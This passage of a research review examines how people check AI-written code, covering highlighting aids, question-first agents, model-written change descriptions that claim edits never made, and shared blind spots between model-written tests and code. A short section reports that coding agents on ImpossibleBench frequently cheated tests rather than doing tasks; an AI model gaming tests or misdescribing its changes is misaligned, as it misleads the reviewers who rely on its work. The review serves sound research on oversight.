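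The marks did change what people edited. Programmers left 54% of the likely-edit tokens alone when they were unmarked and 35% when they were marked. This is useful if the marks are in the right places, but it could also lead people to overlook unmarked code. In the base 7 program, deleting the marked zero was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with marks on likely edits submitted that version, as did three of the ten with marks on unlikely tokens and two of the eleven with no marks. Those with marks on likely edits submitted it soonest, which might be a sign of overreliance on the marks, but only eight people submitted it in total, which is too few to tell.

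The more successful marks also came from people who had already repaired the same code, an advantage no ordinary tool would have. A practical version would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, perhaps from records of earlier edits. Even perfect marks can only point to code that exists, so they would not reveal a missing permission check.

### Questions before an agent starts work

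With a coding agent, the programmer may never learn which choices the agent made for her. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks about those choices before the agent writes the code. In the shop, it might ask whether the $50 limit applies to the amount before discounts. Aporia keeps the programmer's answers in a list she can edit and writes a group of tests for each decision. It then has the agent write the code and run the tests.

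Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 25 minutes per task to extend a web application for managing conference paper submissions, either by controlling who could see each paper's details or by building a ranked list of possible reviewers for each paper.

After each task, participants described the rules their program enforced, without access to the code, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the program. Of the rules they described, 12.1% were wrong when they had used Claude Code and 4.7% when they had used Aporia, a significant difference. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when those users could open a paper's PDF.

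Kasibatla and colleagues measured whether participants understood the program, not whether they found defects, so a participant who accurately described a bad rule counted as correct. Understanding still matters for review, because someone who believes the program keeps outsiders away from the papers has little reason to test whether it does.

Aporia's questions probably explain much of the result. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and several said the questions raised points they hadn't considered. With Claude Code, seven participants voiced doubts about their design only when they had to describe it in the survey. But programmers can still answer Aporia's questions without thinking, and one participant admitted to just clicking "yes" on some of them. The tool also can't help with a decision that it doesn't raise and the programmer doesn't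 think of.

The tests seem to have contributed less. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with either tool's tests, and most checked the program by trying it out. Any method that depends on people approving tests may face the same problem. TiCoder's participants judged two one-line examples per task, whereas Aporia presented whole groups of tests, which people found too long to read. They used Aporia's list of decisions much more because they could take it in at a glance.

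### Advice on tests, or finished tests

An AI assistant can also suggest what to test and let the programmer write the tests. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) describe TestCompass, an assistant they built to do this. It finds lines that no test has run, then recommends a behaviour to test, an action that triggers it and the result to expect. They compared it with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will write the tests for the programmer.

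Eighteen students with less than a year's experience of unit testing wrote tests for two Java programs, one that steers a rover around a grid and one that scores a bowling game. Eight used TestCompass and ten used a general assistant.

| | Rover, advice only | Rover, general assistant | Bowling, advice only | Bowling, general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent working on tests | 73% | 32% | 59% | 23% |
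| Students who ran tests or inspected the results | 7 of 8 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Tests submitted (mean) | 12 | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Requirements covered | 85% | 91% | 89% | 96% |
| Planted faults caught | 79% | 85% | 81% | 92% |

Fang and colleagues describe the quality of the tests as mostly comparable, because the differences in requirements covered and faults caught weren't significant. But all four comparisons favour the general assistants, and a study with 18 students could easily miss a real disadvantage of ten percentage points for TestCompass. One student assigned to TestCompass used a general assistant instead and was counted in that group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

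Screen recordings suggest that half the students with a general assistant submitted tests for the rover program without running them or looking at the results. Students rated the general assistants 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 for TestCompass. The study assessed the students' tests and didn't ask them to tell correct code from incorrect code, so it can't show whether either kind of help makes someone a better reviewer.

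### Better judgement or less effort

The table compares the aids for which accuracy was measured. The second figure in each pair is for people without the aid, and an asterisk marks a significant difference. Participants rated their own effort and stress after each task, on a scale from 0 to 100 in the rows with figures.

| Aid | Accuracy | Time | Reported load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving tests | 84%, 40% judged correctly* | 284 s, 328 s | 28.0, 45.5* |
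| Supplying outputs | 64%, 40% judged correctly | 254 s, 328 s | 29.5, 45.5* |
| Live values | 0, 6 failures | No significant difference | Lower in one task of two* |
| Marks on likely edits | 50%, 38% of tests passed | 8.6 min, 9.3 min | 43.5, 49.5 |
| Marks on unlikely tokens | 30%, 38% of tests passed | 9.6 min, 9.3 min | 46.4, 49.5 |
| Aporia, compared with Claude Code | 4.7%, 12.1% of rules misdescribed* | Not compared | No significant difference |

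Approving tests is the only aid in the table that reliably helped people judge code, though Aporia reliably improved their knowledge of what their program did. Supplying outputs and watching live values made some of the work feel easier, but their effect on correctness is uncertain. Marks on likely edits mainly reduced typing. People added significantly fewer characters with these marks (92) than without them (149), but they worked faster only in comparison with the less useful marks.

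Programmers' own impressions of a task are a poor guide to whether a tool helped them. In the TiCoder study, people who supplied outputs were as confident as people who approved tests, but fewer of them were right. In the letter-pair task, people with the live display rated their own performance slightly lower than the others did. People who miss a fault can be satisfied with their work, and Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that those who gave the lower ratings knew of a fault and had run out of time trying to fix it.

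### From one function to a large change

Most of these experiments used functions short enough to read in a minute or two, so the results may not carry over to work on a much larger scale. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly commits (saved sets of edits) grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived.

Questions about examples could carry over quite well when a change affects something the user can see, as the shop's handling fee does. But TiCoder's rule for choosing questions would require generating five versions of the whole 900-line change and running them all on the same orders, which would be much harder. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to judge tests that need elaborate set-up, as database and network tests often do.

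Live values need a complete program that runs on a small input. A single order passing through a checkout may set thousands of values in dozens of files, and the reviewer would have to know which ones to look at. A larger program would also have more marks. In the highlighting study, some programmers ignored the marks on unlikely tokens because there were so many, even though the programs were at most a few dozen lines long.

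Aporia's study comes closest to ordinary work, because participants extended an existing program with a current agent. But they had only 25 minutes, and the tasks deliberately left many decisions open. Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that the method suits bug fixes or refactoring. They also didn't test whether participants would still understand the program if they had to change it weeks later. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which people who used coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less well. They lost most of that advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent.

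In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers used AI to help them understand a change more often when the change was large, complex, or in an unfamiliar part of the codebase. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. The tools may not have caused this difficulty, since people with too much to review have more reason to try them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' fatigue, their tendency to trust automated output, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

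## Do model-written explanations help reviewers?

Agents usually write a description of each change they propose, and they can explain much more when asked. Reading the description of a 900-line change takes about a minute, far less time than reading the change itself.

Suppose the shop's owner wants the checkout to reject invalid quantities. The agent might summarise the whole change as "The checkout now rejects invalid quantities." It might comment on particular lines, or explain a design choice, such as putting the check in one function because two pages need it. It might list risks and assumptions, for instance that the shop sells only whole units. The reviewer can also ask it questions, such as what happens when a customer types "ten".

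Advocates of model-written explanations point out that edited lines don't show what their author intended. An explanation can state that intent, list risks so the reviewer knows where to look, and summarize the change so she has less to read.

The objection is that a model writes just as fluently about wrong code as about right code. Because its input also includes the request, its summary may describe what the owner asked for, or what the model planned to do, rather than what the code does. A reviewer who sees that the summary matches the request may then conclude that the code does too. Training could make this worse if developers reward descriptions that people approve of. Models may then learn to write convincing descriptions, much as the model that Wen and colleagues trained learned to write convincing programs.

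### "Rejects invalid input"

Here is the agent's code for the quantity, with its test:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    try:
        quantity = int(text)
    except ValueError:
        quantity = 1
    return max(quantity, 1)

def test_rejects_invalid_quantity():
    assert read_quantity("-3") >= 1
```

`int` turns text into a whole number and raises an error if it can't. The code catches that error and uses 1 instead. A customer who wants ten mugs but types "1o", with a letter o, gets one mug and no warning.

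A reviewer who starts from the summary looks for the code that handles invalid quantities. She finds the line that catches the error, confirms that "1o" doesn't crash the checkout, and sees that no quantity below 1 can get through. The test has the right name and passes. Everything she checked is true, so she approves the change.

A reviewer who starts from the code follows "1o" through the function and sees that it returns 1. She might describe the function as "treats anything it can't read as 1". When she then reads "rejects" in the summary, she knows that either the summary or the code is wrong, and she can check the owner's request to find out which. Without the summary, she might have taken the 1 for a deliberate default.

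Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for a model's review comments. A reviewer who reads the summary first can still catch the fault by treating "rejects" as a prediction and entering "1o" to check whether it produces an error.

### More trust, but in what?

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of explanation affects reviewers. The explanations covered a model's verdict on a change, not code the model had written, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent's descriptions of its own code.

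The 34 participants, recruited online, all knew some Python, and about half worked as developers. Each judged nine changes of fewer than 55 lines from a public collection of algorithms. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw only the recommendation for three of the changes, and the recommendation with a list of reasons for another three. For the remaining three, they also saw highlighted code, with a further explanation when they pointed at it. The researchers varied only what they displayed, so the recommendations were the same in every condition. This matters because Jin and Chen found that asking a model to explain its recommendation can change it.

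| | Verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Followed the verdict | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Average time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

Only two differences between conditions were significant. People trusted the model more with inline explanations than with a bare verdict, and followed it more often with a list of reasons than with a bare verdict. A programming error made some changes appear more often in one condition than in another, so the changes themselves may account for part of the differences.

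Every recommendation in the experiment matched the project's decision, so the experiment didn't measure whether people could detect a wrong verdict. A participant who followed every recommendation without reading anything would have scored 100%. The model was equally correct in all three conditions, but participants rated it highest with inline explanations on a statement about trust that included "I can count on it to be correct all the time".

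Higher trust therefore does not mean better detection, and it could even make detection worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that the inline explanations gave people more to object to. Every written answer that disputed or doubted the model's reasoning came from participants who saw those explanations. One participant overruled the model's verdict after noticing that its argument seemed to contradict it. Reviewers need this kind of scrutiny, but overruling the model lowered a participant's agreement score whether or not the objection was good.

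The explanations were also long for a change of fewer than 55 lines. The reasons averaged 320 words and the inline explanations another 473, which may be why they saved no measurable time. The experiments on overreliance suggest that explanations help when they make checking easier, and about 800 words of argument don't make a short function easier to check.

### What practitioners ask for

Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked 17 practitioners what makes it hard to review a model's changes across several files. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, collaborated on the study. The practitioners complained that agents don't mention the alternatives they considered or the assumptions they made, and that they present risky code as confidently as routine code.

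Seven of the 17 returned to sketch a better tool. They wanted an overview first, with diagrams and a walk-through of the reasons for the change. Next they wanted a risk rating for each file and line, based on how rarely people had changed it in the past. Finally, they wanted the change divided into "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests. The tool would link each chunk to the part of the request it carries out.

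Some of these ideas depend less than others on the model's honesty. A tool can calculate the risk ratings from the project's history without the model, but the walk-through is only as reliable as the model that writes it. Linking chunks to the request could make checking easier by putting the owner's words "reject invalid quantities" beside the line `quantity = 1`.

In a follow-up survey, 43 people watched an animated demonstration of the tool. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that seemed to come from language models. On a five-point scale, the 43 participants rated the chunk level highest, at 3.91, and the overview lowest, at 3.50, and 63% expected the tool to help them make better merge decisions. None of them had reviewed a change with it, so the study can't show whether the tool helps reviewers find defects.

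In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what they want to see before they review a change. A clear statement of intent was the most popular choice for both human and AI changes, but fewer people chose it for AI changes (47.7%, against 70.3% for human changes). More people wanted a note of which parts a model had written when the change came from AI (35.6%, against 11.7%), and more wanted a statement from someone who can explain and maintain the change (33.9%, against 16.3%).

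Only 8.8% of respondents said that the description, or an explanation from the person who had prompted the agent, most often convinced them to approve an AI change. For 55.2%, it was their own reasoning through the critical cases. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that reviewers still want explanations. Even when the automatic checks had passed, they were less willing to accept an AI change than a human one without further explanation. The gap was widest for refactorings, where 146 people rated the AI change lower and 21 rated it higher. These are self-reports, but the two surveys are consistent if reviewers use an explanation to decide what to check rather than as a check in itself.

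### How often descriptions and code disagree

Reviewers have some reason for caution. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored the descriptions of 23,247 agent changes on GitHub from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

The first part measures whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the change touches the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests. The third measures whether the wording suits the type of task. A description counted as a serious mismatch if it scored below 0.61.

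By this measure, 406 changes (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. On 600 descriptions the researchers had labelled by hand, the score detected 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were actual mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be a little over 2%.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly wrong descriptions by type of fault. The most common type, at 45.4%, described changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or generic text. For refactorings, the most common fault was leaving out changes, which supports reviewers' wish for more explanation of refactorings.

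Many of the mismatches were probably easy to spot. GitHub Copilot's agent accounted for 234 of the 406, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which may mean the description is just a plan for work the agent never finished.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the mismatched changes and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections. The mismatched changes also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for the others. The study's breakdown by agent, which omits a small number of changes, gives averages of about 34 and 13 hours, so a few very slow merges seem to inflate both overall figures.

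The summary of `read_quantity` would probably pass this test because it describes a short change briefly, suits the task, and mentions no unchanged files. The score doesn't distinguish "rejects" from "replaces", so the 1.7% is a poor guide to how often a description contains an error that would mislead a careful reader.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resemble the edited code slightly more closely than human descriptions do, with an average similarity of 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. But a false description can resemble the code as closely as a true one. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that the data behind the mismatch study end on 1 August 2025, before recent improvements in AI coding.

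### Do descriptions save time?

The best evidence that model-written explanations help reviewers comes from 2023. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024) compared 17,177 changes that used Copilot for PRs, an early tool that wrote descriptions, with 50,695 that didn't. After adjusting for differences such as size and the author's experience, the study estimated that changes with generated descriptions closed 19.3 hours sooner and had 1.57 times the odds of being merged.

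Those hours include the time a change spends waiting, and the tool wasn't assigned at random. As with Copilot's reviews, a quicker merge may also mean less careful reading. The study measured speed and merging, not defects. Developers often had to add information the tool left out. Links to related issues and documents made up 22.7% of the additions, the purpose of the change 12.8%, and testing information 9.2%.

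Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that changes with more structured descriptions closed faster. OpenAI's Codex was the only one of five agents that often used headings and lists. Its changes had the highest merge rate, 82.6%, and closed in a median of 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so either people had read these changes before opening the pull request or they hardly read them at all. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that the changes may have been easier.

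Extra material can also slow a reviewer down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a controlled experiment from late 2024 in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at a change when it came with AI-written patches, because they felt responsible for checking those too. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches so that reviewers had to open them to see them. The experiment tested patches rather than explanations, but a reviewer who takes a long description seriously has to check it as well.

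A tool that answers reviewers' questions on demand might avoid this drawback, but developers don't necessarily prefer it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the company WirelessCar, one that started with a model's review and one that responded only to questions. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them find more defects.

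### Which explanations a reviewer can check

An explanation is most useful if it makes a claim that the code could contradict. The agent might have made these claims about the quantity change:

| Form | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The checkout rejects invalid quantities | Enter "1o" and look for an error |
| Comment beside a line | The quantity is at least 1 from here on | Follow 0 and -3 through the line |
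| Reason for a design | Two pages need this function | Search the code for its uses |
| Assumptions and risks | The shop sells only whole units | Ask the owner |
| Answer to a question | Typing "ten" produces an error | Type "ten" |

Reviewers can easily check summaries, comments and answers that describe the code's behaviour, but vague claims such as "improves input handling" are hard to check. When a model gives a reason for a design, reviewers can check the facts behind it, but not whether the model really chose the design for that reason. Checking a list of assumptions takes someone who knows the business, and no one can confirm from the code that the list is complete. To find what a summary omits, reviewers have to compare it with the full list of edited files.

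### Separating trust from accuracy

To learn whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to include cases where the reviewer should say no. Suppose an experiment gave these results:

| | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% |
| Explanation A | 85% | 55% |
| Explanation B | 85% | 25% |

A model-written explanation might make reviewers more willing to approve any change, or it might help them tell sound changes from faulty ones. Researchers couldn't distinguish these effects in an experiment with only sound changes, and reviewers might report the same trust in either case.

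Gao and colleagues propose a design of this kind, combining their three levels of explanation with correct and flawed recommendations. For an agent's own descriptions, researchers would also have to vary whether the description is true. An honest summary of a faulty change ("replaces invalid quantities with 1") might expose the fault to a reviewer who never opens the code. A false summary ("rejects invalid quantities") might hide the fault even from a reviewer who reads the code. Researchers should record trust separately from verdicts and count a fault as found only if the reviewer can name an input that triggers it. They could also show half the reviewers the summary first and the rest the code first, giving both groups the same total time, to test whether order matters as much as it does in the quantity example.

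## Do tests and code from the same model fail together?

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to waive the handling fee on orders of $50 or more before discounts, and the agent takes this to mean the amount after discounts. It writes a function and a test, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def handling_fee(goods, coupon):
    return 0 if goods - coupon >= 5000 else 300

def test_order_with_coupon():
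    assert handling_fee(6000, 1500) == 300
```

A customer with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon should pay no fee. The function charges $3 and the test expects $3, so the test passes. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail, making the correction look like a mistake.

An agent may write such a test because it misread the request and carried the misreading into both the function and the test, or because it worked out the expected result from the function it had just written.

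### How often two checks miss the same defect

If one check misses a defect with probability *m*₁ and another misses it with probability *m*₂, both miss it with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂ only when the misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checks tend to miss the same defects and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

A positive covariance can arise simply because some defects are harder to catch than others. Take 100 defects, of which 80 are slips, such as `>` for `>=`, and 20 are misreadings of the request. Say the tests miss 10% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings, and an AI reviewer does the same. Each check then misses 8 + 18 = 26 defects. Independence would predict that both miss 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.068 of the total, or about 7 defects. But the number that both miss is

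80 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8 + 16.2 = 17.

The covariance is 0.17 − 0.068, or about 0.10, even though the two checks miss slips independently of each other and also miss misreadings independently.

If the team improves its tests until they catch every slip, the tests will miss 18 defects instead of 26, but the number that escape both checks will fall only from 17 to 16.2. If the team instead halves the share of misreadings that its tests miss, 8.9 defects will escape both checks.

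### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers of critical systems faced the problem of programs failing together long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority is almost never wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs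 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed.

Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. In one pair, version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed. Version 20 failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so independent failures would have overlapped on about 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 inputs.

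About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a shared mistake in geometry, not to the specification.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the student programmers' work a casual classroom exercise and said 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. His own group's study of six versions found only one identical pair among the 82 faults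 removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA study had published no analysis of shared failures. They added that its programmers had worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, so the versions could differ little. A NASA-led group that tested 20 other programs also found that they didn't fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that group. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to explain by carelessness in a class project.

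Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. By their figures, the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three on about 0.004%. They objected to claims of near-perfect reliability calculated by assuming that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

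Knight and Leveson also concluded that if programmers commonly make a certain error, the people who construct the tests are likely to make it too.

### Do language models share mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The shared failures occurred across languages and companies. For example, to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. This can give the wrong answer when the points form a long, flat triangle, because a smaller circle with the longest side as its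 diameter also contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs. Nearly a third of the groups failed on some inputs, about 416 each on average, because at least two of their three members failed on the same ones.

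In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, independence predicts *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* shared failures. For example, programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests should share one failure. The share of pairs with significantly more shared failures than predicted was 66% on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

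A vote among five programs raised the chance of passing every test from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution, and changing the language helped only a little.

Groups from a single model were nevertheless more reliable overall, at 94%. This is probably because the researchers first discarded programs that failed basic tests, so more of the single-model groups came from the strongest models. A team with one very good model may therefore do better by using it several times than by adding weaker ones, but shouldn't treat the extra runs as independent.

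Models share mistakes outside programming too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The results may differ partly because the first study measured how often models gave the same wrong answer to a question, while the second measured shared failures on tests of programs.

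### Tests that record what the code does

Researchers can learn how much of the problem is copying by comparing tests written before the code with tests written after it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short programs. The researchers kept faulty programs that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests, preferring those whose faults were hardest to expose. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote before any code. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

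So it helps to write the tests first, but even when the model had no code to copy, its tests missed three-quarters of these faults. Either no test used an input that triggers the fault, or the test's expected answer was wrong. Other experiments suggest that wrong expected answers are a large part of the problem. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with the triggering inputs and an explicit description of the right behaviour.

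*Coding Triangle* (2025) scored models' programs on tests generated by the same models. The programs appeared up to 40% more accurate than on the benchmark's own tests when the model supplied both the inputs and the expected answers, but at most 5% more accurate when it supplied only the inputs and a correct program produced the answers. The models' tests still caught some errors in their programs.

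Short exercises may exaggerate or understate the effect. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used real bugs from Java projects in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They counted a test as misguided if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the repaired version. One faulty method, meant to compare two pieces of text, returned "false" when the same text was stored in two different kinds of Java object. A model that saw the method wrote a test expecting "false".

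Zhao and colleagues then had the model describe what the method was for and write tests from that description without seeing the code. The new test expected "true" and exposed the bug. Across 11 models, this approach produced fewer misguided tests and more tests that found the bug. Adding the description while still showing the model the faulty code wasn't enough. But the model writes the description after reading the faulty code, so it may describe the fault as intended. A team that still has the owner's request can use it instead of the model's description.

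### Tests that defend a fault

A misguided test does more harm once it joins a project's regression tests. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and kept the faults that the projects' own tests had missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty changes, with up to six attempts to get each one to pass. Running each test on the faulty and the correct code gives four possible results:

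| On faulty code | On correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is wrong about both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted bug made a function raise an error whenever the caller left out an optional setting. The model's test requires that error, so it fails once someone fixes the function.

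A program planted these faults mechanically, so they can't have come from a misunderstanding that the model repeated in its tests. The model seems to have assumed that the code's behaviour was correct. The set-up encouraged this, because the model had to keep revising its test until it passed on the faulty code. Many test generators, including Meta's ACH, keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded the few that revealed a fault.

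Charoosaei and colleagues also carried the faults and their tests forward through each project's later changes, putting the fault back into every new version. By the end, between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault. This shows that ordinary development rarely corrects such a test, but not how long a real bug would last, since the faults were put back each time. The projects' own tests exposed the fault at some later point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

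### Weak tests and wrong tests

Benchmarks depend on tests too, and weak tests make models look better than they are. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, originally came with few tests for each. In 2023, the EvalPlus project released HumanEval+, which keeps the problems but tests each solution far more thoroughly. Konstantinou and colleagues used HumanEval+ to identify faulty programs for their experiment.

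More tests don't help if some of them reject correct programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives sorting as an example. If the request is only to sort customers by surname, a program may put two customers named Smith in either order. A test that accepts only one order adds a requirement that wasn't in the request. In a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, OpenAI also found tests that reject correct solutions.

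*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites research that often found 34% to 62% of model-written tests to be invalid, mainly because the model had invented something plausible but incorrect. The paper proposes checking the tests against several candidate programs, which should remove many isolated errors of this kind. But if one model wrote all the tests and programs, they may also agree because it misread the task the same way every time.

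A wrong test can do more damage when an agent is writing the code than when a person is. A programmer who thinks the test is mistaken can ask someone, but an agent told to make every test pass may break correct code to do so.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent may also exploit the tests instead of doing the work. This is hard to measure in ordinary projects because a cheating solution that passes can look like an honest one. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures it using versions of coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly, so an agent that passes must have cheated. The leading models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often than weaker ones.

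An agent in that experiment can't succeed honestly, so it probably cheats more often than it would in normal work, where doing the task is often the easiest way to pass. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

Locking or hiding the tests makes cheating harder, but neither would have prevented the shop's wrong fee. The agent that wrote `handling_fee` was building what it thought the owner had asked for, not cheating, and its code would also have passed a locked test that expected the same wrong answer.

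### Where the expected answer should come from

The easiest remedy is to have another model write the tests from the owner's request, without access to the code, so that it can't copy the code. Results from Nogueira and colleagues suggest using a different model rather than giving the same one a new prompt. If the request is ambiguous, though, both models may misinterpret it in the same way.

Two models are more useful for finding disagreements than for voting. In the Colombian law benchmark, voting often discarded a correct answer that at least one model had given. If two models disagree about whether a fee applies to the $60 order, the team should ask the owner rather than a third model.

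An existing program can't contain the agent's misreading, so it is a good reference for behaviour that should stay the same, but it can't be used to check a new rule such as the shop's.

Held-out tests also need expected answers. If the same model writes those answers from the same request, the held-out test for the $60 order may well have $3 as its expected answer too.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* distinguishes the form of a test oracle from the evidence behind it. An exact answer, a general rule and a second program are different forms, but all three can rest on the same misreading of the request. The request's owner knows what she meant, so her approval of an answer is better evidence than any interpretation of her words. An ordinary programmer's approval is weaker evidence, because he may misread the request just as the model did. The programmers whom Kaufman and Murali tested also often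 approved wrong answers.

The owner's time is limited, so the team should ask her about cases where plausible readings differ, as TiCoder does. An $80 order without a coupon has no fee under either reading, so asking about it wouldn't help. The two readings give different results for a $60 order with a $15 coupon, and she can say which is right in a few seconds. If she answers before the agent starts, her answer can go into a locked test, and another model can use it to write more tests.

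A team can test whether its checks still share a blind spot by planting errors in copies of its past changes, including both misreadings of the task and coding slips. It then records which errors the tests miss, which the reviewer misses, and which both miss. If the share missed by both is much higher than the product of the two miss rates, a third check of the same kind is unlikely to help much.

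## Large code migrations at Google, Amazon and elsewhere

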